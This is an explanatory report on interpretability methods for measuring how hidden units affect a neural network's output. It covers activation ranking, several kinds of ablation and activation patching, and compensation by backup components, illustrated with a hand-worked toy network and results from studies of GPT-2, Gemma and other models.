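# Measuring how hidden units affect a neural network's prediction, and choosing which to study

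## What does it mean for a hidden unit to matter?

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the new list on. The first list is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or numerical codes for the words of a sentence, and the last is the output. The numbers in between belong to the hidden layers. Anyone who can run the network can print these numbers, but it is harder to find out which of them matter for a given output, and how much.

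Attribution methods give each hidden unit a number, called its attribution, for its share of the output or of a change in the output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group this work with attribution to parts of the input and attribution to training examples, and argue that all three rely on much the same techniques. The techniques do carry over, but the meaning of the resulting number doesn't always, so it needs to be defined carefully in each case.

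### Units, output scores and baselines

A unit is any intermediate quantity that a method can score, and its activation is its value on a particular input. Four kinds of unit are the most common.

- A neuron is one weighted sum after its nonlinear step, so its activation is a single number. The commonest such step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.
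- A filter is a small grid of weights that an image network slides across the picture, with one activation at every position. It is therefore a group of neurons, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, score it by adding up the scores of its members.
- An attention head is a part of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and it carries information from some positions in a text to others. Its output at each position is a whole list of numbers.
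- A latent is a feature that a sparse autoencoder learns, the autoencoder being a small extra network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. Each latent has an activation of its own and a direction in the activation space of the original network.

Choosing which kind of unit to study already assumes something about how the network works, and that assumption can be wrong. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that studying neurons one by one will not be illuminating if the network stores information in directions that span multiple neurons. A scoring method will still produce a ranking when the unit is badly chosen, but it cannot correct that choice.

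Researchers also have to choose the output score, which is the single number whose response to the units they want to measure. For an image classifier, it might be the logit of the class "cat", which is the score for that class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, show that this choice can change which units are most influential. They gave the image classifier VGG16 a photograph of a sports car and looked for the units with the most influence on the score for "sports car". The top two responded to the wheel and the side of the car. When they kept the same photograph and network but changed the output score to the difference between the scores for "sports car" and "convertible", the most influential unit was now one that responded to the hard top.

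A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer, ending with the output score. A backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which contains the slope of the output score with respect to each unit's activation. If a unit's slope is 3, raising its activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. One backward pass computes the slopes for all units.

A baseline is a reference input, or a reference activation for a hidden unit, that stands in for the absence of a cause. Attribution needs one because, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, crediting a cause with an effect means comparing the world with the cause to a world without it. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) get the reference activations by running the reference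 input through the network and recording each neuron's value. For handwritten digits, they use an all-black image because the background is black. For DNA sequences, an all-zero input would be meaningless, so they use the average frequencies of the four letters. They guide the choice by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" No baseline is neutral, and a different one can give a different attribution for the same unit.

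### A network small enough to work by hand

One input and three hidden units are enough to compare all the main methods with pencil and paper. Let the input x go from a baseline of 0 to a value of 1. The hidden units are h1 = x, h2 = x and h3 = 2x, and the output score is

F = min(h1 + h2, 1) − 0.25·h3.

So F is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input.

| Unit | Activation at x = 0 | Activation at x = 1 | What it does |
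|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 | raises F, with h2 as a backup |
| h2 | 0 | 1 | raises F, with h1 as a backup |
| h3 | 0 | 2 | lowers F |

The first term of F caps h1 + h2 at 1. At x = 1, either unit alone could reach the cap. A single ReLU neuron can produce this cap, since min(h1 + h2, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2). Shrikumar and colleagues use the same kind of capped pair, with two inputs in place of two hidden units, to show where simple importance scores fail. The third unit lowers the output whenever it is active.

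In this report, a positive score means that the unit raises the output score, and a negative score means that the unit lowers it. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, defines the effect of an intervention as the output afterwards minus the output before, so removing a unit that raises the output gives a negative number. That number is positive under the convention used here. A unit with a positive score can still make the prediction worse, because the output score may be a loss, which measures the network's error.

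### Why look past the input?

Attribution to pixels or words is older and better known. Why not stop there?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic reason for studying hidden units, which is that input scores indicate which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. Two models that give the same output for every input may compute it very differently, with one relying on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut.

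A second network can compute the same function as the small one. It has a single hidden unit, u = 2x, and its output, G = min(u, 1) − 0.25·u, equals F for every x. One of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, implementation invariance, requires equal input attributions for networks that compute the same function. Here x is the only input, so any method that accounts for the whole change must give it 0.5 in both networks. But the first network has a backup pair and a unit that only lowers the score, while the second has one unit that does everything. The axiom cannot be stated in the same form for hidden units, because the units of one network have no counterparts in the other. People score hidden units to learn about one particular implementation.

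A second difference between hidden units and pixels is empirical. Leino and colleagues ranked the units of a late layer of VGG16 by their influence on each photograph separately, and by their average influence over all photographs of the class. They then switched units off in order of rank and measured how the class score fell. The average ranking did nearly as well as the individual one for hidden units, but not for pixels. We would expect this if the hidden units stand for things like wheels, since a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph. The test covered five classes and one layer near the output, so the result may not hold for early layers, whose units respond to edges and patches of colour.

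### Four things "important" can mean

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain unit is important for the prediction "cat". The claim could be any of the following.

- The unit is active: its activation on this input is large.
- The output is sensitive to the unit: a small change in the activation would change the output score.
- The unit contributed: some part of the change in the output score, from baseline to input, is owed to it.
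- The unit is necessary: without it, and with the rest of the network running as before, the output score would be different.

Only the first of these can be determined without looking at the network's output. Sensitivity is the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation at one point, and gradients measure it. Contribution is the unit's share of a change in the output that actually occurred. Necessity is about how the output would change without the information the unit carries. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with an uninformative value.

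The four meanings can disagree, as the unit h1 shows. It matters in two senses, because it is active and it contributed to the prediction. F rose from 0 to 0.5 even though h3 lowered it, and only h1 and h2 could have raised it. In the other two senses, h1 does not matter. At x = 1 the sum of h1 and h2 is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in h1 does not affect F. Removing h1 would not change F either, because h2 reaches the cap without it.

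Conversely, a unit can be necessary without having contributed. For example, a unit might have an activation of 5 on every input, including the baseline. It cannot explain why the output differs between the baseline and another input, because its activation is the same on both. But replacing that activation with zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, which may change the output a great deal.

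Which of the four meanings of importance is right depends on the question. An engineer who wants to delete units from a network to save memory cares about necessity. A doctor who asks why the tumour score was high on a particular scan is asking about contribution, and would be misled by a list of units that could each be removed without lowering the score. Errors arise when a method measures one of the four and its user reports another.

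### One input or many

A second, independent ambiguity is which inputs a unit matters for. It can matter for one photograph, for photographs of cats, or for every input the network processes. Leino and colleagues make this choice a separate setting of their method, the "distribution of interest", which can be a single instance, a class or a whole dataset.

Measuring a unit's effect over many inputs means averaging, which loses information. If a unit raises the output score by 1 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 but loses the sign. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list both averages as common practice for gradient scores, and the two can produce quite different rankings.

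This cancellation was rare in one network that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied. They scored the 256 filters of a sentiment classifier on about 4,000 sentences from film reviews and found that almost every filter pushed only towards positive or only towards negative sentiment, so a plain average is fairly safe there. In their image classifier, a handful of filters usually determined the label of a single photograph, but some of those filters responded to glare or to the colour red and also influenced unrelated labels. A filter for glare may be decisive for one picture and irrelevant to the next hundred, which its average over the dataset would not show.

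### Ranking units by activation

The activation itself is the score that takes the least compute. It needs one forward pass and no decision about the output. In the small network the activations are 1, 1 and 2, so h3 ranks first, although it is the only unit that lowers the output.

The activation of a ReLU is never negative, whatever its effect further on, so its size doesn't show whether the unit raises or lowers the score. Activation also depends on how the unit is scaled. Suppose the network computed h3 = 20x and gave it a weight of 0.025 instead of 0.25. F would be the same for every x, but the activation of h3 would be ten times larger, at 20. Activation size therefore measures something other than influence on the output.

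Dhamdhere and colleagues found that activation was a poor guide to a filter's effect in two real networks. They removed filters one at a time on 100 photographs and 100 sentences and recorded the drop in the output score. The correlation between activation and drop was 0.07 for the image classifier and 0.19 for the sentiment classifier. Removal can miss the contribution of a unit that has backups, so these figures bear only on whether a filter is necessary. The experiment also showed that the sign of an effect matters, because for most sentences the positive and negative effects largely cancelled and the prediction reflected the difference between them.

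Activation does a little better when judged over a whole class. Leino and colleagues kept a subset of the units in one VGG16 layer, set the rest to zero and measured how many images of a class the reduced network still recognised. For chainsaws, the full network recognised 14%, the best subset chosen by activation recognised 21%, and the best chosen by influence recognised 71%. The best subsets chosen by activation beat the full network on all five classes tested, so activation carries some information. However, matching the full network took at least half of the units when they were chosen by activation, but as few as 1% when they were chosen by influence. With only about 1% of the units, chosen by activation, the network recognised none of the images.

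Researchers who want to change a language model's behaviour through its latents still typically choose them by the texts that activate them most, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025). *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested activation as a way to choose latents in Google's language model Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using questions it had answered correctly about short passages. Setting the ten most active latents to zero left 91.8% of the answers exactly right, while setting the ten with the highest product of gradient and activation to zero left 51.2%. Only 18% of the latents in the top half of the activation ranking were also in the top half of the other ranking.

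Their most telling result came from keeping the passage, changing the question and ranking the latents again, without removing any. About 90% of the top half by activation stayed the same, compared with about 50% for the gradient ranking. A passage in this dataset has about 120 words and a question about ten, so most of the text and most of the activations didn't change, even though the answer was different. An activation score has no term for the output, so on a fixed input it would give the same ranking whether the researcher was studying the output "cat" or "dog".

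Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend activation size as a first-pass screen, to be followed by a stricter test, and note that a later layer may cancel even a very strong activation. The screen can rule out most units. The autoencoder in the Gemma experiment has about 131,000 latents, of which about 103 were active on an average input. If the baseline is zero, the inactive latents cannot have contributed anything on that input, and a researcher can set them aside. But if the baseline is an input on which some of them are active, their inactivity may help explain the prediction, and the screen would miss this.

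## What happens when a unit is removed or replaced?

To measure how a unit affects the output, a researcher can change the unit's activation, run the later layers on the changed value and compare the output scores. The effect of the intervention is

effect = output score with the unit intact − output score with the unit replaced.

In the small network at x = 1, h1 and h2 each have an effect of 0, because when either one alone is set to 0, the other compensates. Setting h3 to 0 raises F from 0.5 to 1, so the effect of h3 is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

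The method has two origins. One is pruning, the shrinking of a network by deleting parts of it. In 1989 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky published a pruning method called skeletonization. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and deleted the least relevant units. The other origin is causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for finding the intermediate quantity through which a cause has its effect. Vig and colleagues applied it to gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They took a prompt about a nurse, replaced "nurse" with "man", and recorded the activations on the changed prompt. They then ran the original prompt again, gave one unit its activation from the changed prompt, and measured how the balance between "he" and "she" shifted. Current methods are still used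 both to find what a network can do without, as in pruning, and to find which unit carried a particular difference, as in mediation analysis, and these two purposes call for different replacements.

### What to put in the unit's place

Later layers need a value from the unit, so removing it always means replacing its output with another value. Five replacements are common. To compare them on the small network, let half of its inputs be x = 0 and half be x = 1.

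Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. In a transformer, attention heads and other blocks add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream. Zeroing a head's output is therefore the same as deleting the head, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Zero ablation measures the effect of removing a part without adjusting anything else. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. A unit whose activation is 5 on every input can therefore seem very important under zero ablation, although it carries no information about the input.

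Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average over some set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its variation around that average, and explains that zero ablation removes both while mean ablation removes only the variation. The unit that is always at 5 has no variation, so its effect under mean ablation is exactly 0. In the small network, the average of h3 is 1. Replacing h3 with 1 gives effects of −0.25 at x = 1 and +0.25 at x = 0, which cancel when averaged over inputs.

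The choice between replacing a unit's activation with zero and replacing it with the mean matters more in some networks than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon, once with each value, and comparing the losses in accuracy. In five families of language models, the two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in those models were close to zero, so the two replacement values were nearly the same. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose average activations often differ clearly from zero.

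Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random. The replacement is always a value that the unit produces, though perhaps not in combination with the other units' current activations. The unit's average activation, however, can be a value that it never takes. For example, h1 is always 0 or 1 on these inputs, and its average is 0.5.

Activation patching uses a second input that the researcher has matched to the first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry many facts, including that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a unit harms the prediction if the unit matters for any of these. Patching in its activation from "The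 Louvre is in" changes only what depends on the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would pick out units that deal with the language. The effect therefore shows whether the unit carries the difference between the two prompts. Patching a unit whose activation is the same on both prompts has no effect, even if the unit is essential to the prediction.

The last option is to fit the replacement value. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024) propose in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaces the unit's value with the constant that reduces the network's performance on a task the least.

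### Losing information and inserting it

Li and Janson begin their case for a fitted constant by distinguishing two kinds of damage. The first is deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers used. The second is spoofing, where the replacement inserts information that is false or makes no sense. The network may then treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may receive a contradictory combination of activations, unlike anything in its training, and produce an incoherent result.

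Removing a unit's information can produce a very different loss from replacing it with a value from another input, even when the same information is lost. Suppose that a classifier relies on one unit to tell input x from input x′, and gives label A a probability of 1 on x and label B a probability of 1 on x′. If the unit's information disappeared, a sensible output would be one half for each label. The usual loss here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It would be log 2, or about 0.69. If instead the unit gets its value from x′ while the network processes x, the network gives label B a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

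The small network does not need h1, because h2 always has the same value as h1, and the network gives the correct output on both inputs when h1 is fixed at 0. Resample ablation can still make h1 look necessary by spoofing the network, which means giving it a false signal. At x = 0 the correct output is 0, but F jumps to 1 if h1 receives the value 1 from the other input. Averaging such results would suggest that the network needs h1, although the error comes from the false signal.

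Real activations can still form contradictory combinations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple geometric case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the origin and so lies outside the disc. The same happens with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

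Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless when it doesn't affect the later computation, and pernicious when it activates pathways that natural inputs don't activate or causes changes in behaviour that the experiment doesn't detect. Li and Janson similarly focus on how the later layers respond, because nearly any intervention creates an unnatural combination of values, since one neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the others in its layer. They add that spoofing can happen even when the combination is natural, if it belongs to the wrong input.

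### The constant that does least damage

Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and M(x, a) for its output on x with the unit set to a. Let L be a loss that measures how far the second output is from the first. For a constant a, the average loss over the task is

g(a) = E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where X is a random input from the task and E takes the average. The optimal constant a\* is the value of a that makes g(a) smallest. Li and Janson call the loss of the ablated network minus the loss of the intact one the ablation loss gap. This subtraction runs in the opposite order from the effect defined above, so a large positive gap means that the network does badly without the unit.

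No uninformative replacement gives a smaller gap than the constant a\*. To prove this, let A be any replacement, possibly random, that is independent of the input X. In zero ablation and mean ablation, A is always the same number, and in resample ablation it is the unit's activation on an independent input. Because A is independent of X, the average loss when A equals a is g(a), so the overall loss is the average of g(A). Since g(a\*) is no larger than g(a) for any a, it is no larger than this average. Subtracting the intact network's loss, which is the same in every case, gives the same inequality for the gap.

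The proof requires A to be independent of the input. An activation from a matched prompt depends on the input, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, and it can therefore carry useful information. So optimal ablation isn't guaranteed to do better than using an activation from a matched prompt.

In the small network, with the squared difference between outputs as the loss, the gaps are as follows.

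| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The best constant for h1 is 0, which doesn't increase the loss. The average of h1, 0.5, carries no more information about the input than 0 does, so the entire gap of 0.125 from using the average is spoofing. For h3, the best constant is the average, 1. Li and Janson show that the average is always best when the output depends linearly on the unit and the loss is a squared difference. This applies to h3 but not to h1, because h1 passes through the cap. The choice of replacement also changes the ranking. h1 ranks above h3 under mean or resample ablation, but below it under optimal ablation, where h1 has no importance.

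No formula gives the constant a\* for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the unit's average on the task and adjust it by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the loss.

### A comparison on one language task

Li and Janson compared the replacements on indirect object identification, a task used in many studies of language models. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right continuation is "John". They made the matched prompts by replacing the names with random other names. The network was GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They ablated each of the 144 heads and the 12 other blocks one at a time and measured the gap in KL divergence. In their results, "counterfactual" means an activation from the matched prompt.

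| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

By the proof above, any amount by which a zero, mean or resample gap exceeds the optimal gap comes from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing makes up about 89% of the zero-ablation gap and two thirds of the mean-ablation gap. Most of what these methods measure on this task is therefore spoofing rather than lost information.

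The correlations with counterfactual ablation are weaker evidence. Li and Janson use it as a benchmark because a matched prompt changes only a few words and so causes few contradictions, and they consider it perhaps the best of the earlier methods for that reason. But counterfactual ablation has its own faults, and it agrees with optimal ablation less well than the median suggests. The optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must account for most of that difference, and these are likely to be the ones a researcher cares about.

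Other researchers had worked out by hand which connections in GPT-2 small perform this task. Li and Janson also ablated everything outside this handmade set and compared the result with that of sets found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best set of the same size had a gap 29% lower than the handmade set's. Under the other methods, sets smaller than the handmade one had gaps 84% to 85% lower. A plausible explanation is that spoofing by the ablated parts increased the handmade set's gap under the other methods, but this assumes that the handmade set contains the right connections.

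### Is the best performance without the unit the right thing to measure?

Optimal ablation measures the best the network could have done on the task without the unit's information. Li and Janson argue that importance should be defined this way. If two replacements both carry no information about the input and one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information. This is a good argument against treating a zero-ablation gap as a measure of information. It doesn't show that the optimal gap is free from error, and there are reasons to think that a fitted constant can make the ablated network look better than it should.

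One reason is that the constant is fitted to a particular task. Suppose that every prompt in the task states the location of a landmark, and that one unit signals "the answer is a place". The unit's activation hardly varies across these prompts, so replacing it with a constant preserves the signal. The gap is therefore close to zero, even though the network needs the signal. Mean ablation has the same problem. Measuring the gap on prompts that weren't used for fitting, as Li and Janson did in a separate experiment on factual recall, is a sensible precaution but wouldn't help here, because the new prompts would also be about landmarks.

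Another concern is that the fitting could activate a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson concede this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a network with many dormant mechanisms for the same job would be wasting capacity. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a related danger. They added hidden pathways to four language models, all inactive on every test prompt without intervention, and then trained interventions to switch the model's answer. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", three of the four kinds of pathway supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successful switches.

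Natural networks may contain few such routes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammatical task when Liu and Chen prevented the intervention from using the directions that actually carried the answer. All these interventions swapped trained directions between prompts, which allows far more freedom than choosing a single constant, as optimal ablation does. The experiment shows what optimisation can do, but how much this affects optimal ablation is still unknown.

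Whether any of this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who deletes a head can keep a constant in its place using almost no memory. García-Carrasco and colleagues do this with the mean, which they add to the residual stream as a fixed term. For that engineer, the right measure is performance with the best constant. It is also the best of the five for measuring how much information about the input a unit supplies. Zero is the right choice for a researcher who wants to know what the trained network would do if the unit stopped producing any output, and the resulting damage is part of what that researcher wants to measure.

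### Noising and denoising

Activation patching uses two runs, one on the original input and one on the reference input, and the patch can go in either direction. In noising, the researcher puts a reference activation into the original run and looks for damage to the output. In denoising, the researcher puts an original activation into the reference run and looks for recovery of the output. In both cases, the unit's effect is the output with its original activation minus the output with its reference activation, but the rest of the network is run on the original input in noising and on the reference input in denoising.

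With x = 1 as the original input and x = 0 as the reference, the small network gives these effects.

| Unit | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
| h3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Noising h1 doesn't change F, because h2 is still 1. But in the reference run h2 is 0, so restoring h1 to its original value of 1 raises F from 0 to 1, the largest effect in the network. The effect of h3 is the same size whether it is noised or restored, because its contribution doesn't depend on the other units.

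Heimersheim and Nanda describe the pattern with logic gates. The pair h1 and h2 works like an OR gate. Either unit is enough, so only denoising can identify them one at a time. With an AND gate, only noising can. If the output were min(h1, h2), noising either unit would lower it from 1 to 0, but denoising either unit alone would leave it at 0. Noising therefore tests whether a unit is necessary to keep the behaviour, denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other.

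Both AND and OR gates can occur in language models. An attention head that depends on an earlier head forms an AND gate with it. In the indirect-object task, when researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads take over part of its work, so the original and backup heads form an imperfect OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising would still have revealed the original head's effect, but at around a third of its full size.

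Denoising can miss early units in a deep network, because a late unit already contains the results of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". With random words as the reference prompt, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, while denoising the head alone does not, so someone who ran only this test would credit only the neuron. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the codes for both words. A researcher has to run both tests to learn that the neuron is the last of several steps.

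For a first pass, *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, makes noising the default and recommends denoising to find components that can flip a decision on their own. It reserves zero ablation for cases where no matched pair exists. Reward models score a chatbot's answers and are trained on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, so the training data already provides matched inputs.

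### Choosing the reference prompt

In most studies, researchers have to write the reference prompts, and the wording determines what patching can detect. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) states that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". That study of multiple-choice questions used one set of reference prompts that changed which symbol marked the correct answer and another that changed the answer's content.

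Heimersheim and Nanda work through the options for the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary".

| Names in the reference prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes John, the first name instead of the second | The identity and the position of the answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes John, still the second name | The identity of the answer, but not its position |
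| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |

A head that tracks only the position of the answer would show an effect with the first reference prompt but not with the second. Its absence from the second list of results would not be evidence that the head is unimportant to the prediction.

Two reference prompts can have the same answer but test different things. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how language models count letters, with prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". One reference prompt replaces "apple" with "ada", and the other asks for p's instead of a's. Both change the right answer from one to two, but patching from the first traces information about the word, while patching from the second traces information about the letter being counted.

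Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes while exploring, since these narrow down what each unit carries. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they advise varying everything it mentions. They also prefer swapping words to the older technique of making the reference input by adding random noise to the numerical codes for the words. With slightly too little noise, the model could still recover the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends replacing words, after experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Comparisons between methods should also use the same input pairs. The benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore gives all entrants one fixed counterfactual for each input.

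Some behaviours have no good reference prompt. Patching copies activations position by position, so the two prompts have to line up word for word. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the patch would put the activation for "a" where "city" belongs. Misspelt words and directions given in a different order cause the same problem. The problem is worse for broad abilities such as grammar, which occur in text with all kinds of structure. Replacing an activation with a mean or a fitted constant doesn't require aligned prompts, and Li and Janson regard this as a main advantage of their method for studying ordinary text.

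### Results that depend on the set-up

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that the choice of replacement value can change which components a study identifies for the same model and task. Several recent studies therefore repeat their main experiment with a second or third replacement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which claims that different neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct serve different domains of ability, used counterfactual values in its main experiments and then repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. With zero ablation, removing the top 0.1% of neurons for a domain lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on that domain's tasks and by 0.7 points on the others. The choice of replacement is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

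Even when different replacements give similar results, the chosen units may not be special, because any disturbance may harm performance. In the study of grammatical agreement, mean ablation lowered performance by 7.88% on average for the selected units and by 5.82% for randomly chosen ones, so most of the apparent effect would have occurred with randomly chosen units. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison for an image model, which measures how much of the effect any disturbance of the same size at the same place would produce.

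The code can also ablate the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in an existing program. GPT-2 joins the outputs of the heads in a layer, then mixes them by multiplying them by a matrix. The program set a slice of the result to zero after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of the whole of one head's. The output would not have revealed the error. Huang compared the program with a corrected version on a word-copying task. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common.

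The output score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and 0% of a set of sums. Accuracy on the sums could not fall, and on the copying task a head could lose much of its influence without changing the top answer. The log-probability of the right answer changes whenever the model's confidence in it does, and it showed differences on both tasks. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, because it filters out units that raise both. In denoising, however, the reference run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the network can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. They recommend checking the two logits separately.

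## How is credit divided among units that overlap or work together?

Removing the three units of the small network one at a time gives effects of 0, 0 and −0.5. These add up to −0.5, although F rose by 0.5 from the baseline to the input. Removing h1 and h2 together lowers F from 0.5 to −0.5, an effect of 1, so removing units one at a time misses the entire contribution of h1 and h2.

When two units are useful only together, adding their separate effects overstates their joint effect. Suppose the output is min(h1, h2) and both units equal 1. Setting either unit to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to 0. The separate effects add up to 2, which counts the same credit twice.

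The interaction between two units is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It is 1 for the capped pair and −1 for the pair in min(h1, h2). If all interactions in a network were zero, removing units one at a time would divide the credit correctly, but in trained language models interactions are often far from zero.

### Compensation for lost parts

Researchers first noticed such compensation in the backup heads of GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network must learn to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla that was trained without dropout.

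One study used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, it measured every layer's direct effect, which is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the top answer, excluding its influence on later layers. After an attention layer's output was replaced, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit than before. Late MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention, had been lowering that logit and now lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these changes were largest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

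Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the direct effect lost by ablating a head, minus the actual drop in the logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The amount varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

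Part of this repair comes from LayerNorm, the step in which a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so everything that remains is divided by a smaller number and has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

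### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that losing a unit does not switch on other units that were inactive before. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value on one statement to the value on its opposite, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step. If a unit acts only when another is lost, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 units changed roughly in a straight line. For 52 of them, which the paper calls counterweights, the contribution grew steadily as the main signal weakened.

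A straight line alone doesn't show that a unit was opposing the answer. In the small network, h2's contribution follows the straight line 1 − h1 when h1 is between 0 and 1, yet h2 never lowers the output. Better evidence comes from the intact model, where some counterweights did oppose the verdict. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B lowered it by 2.1, on a scale where the whole network's effect was 9.5. The experiment covered one task, and Ahmad and colleagues picked the later units for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere.

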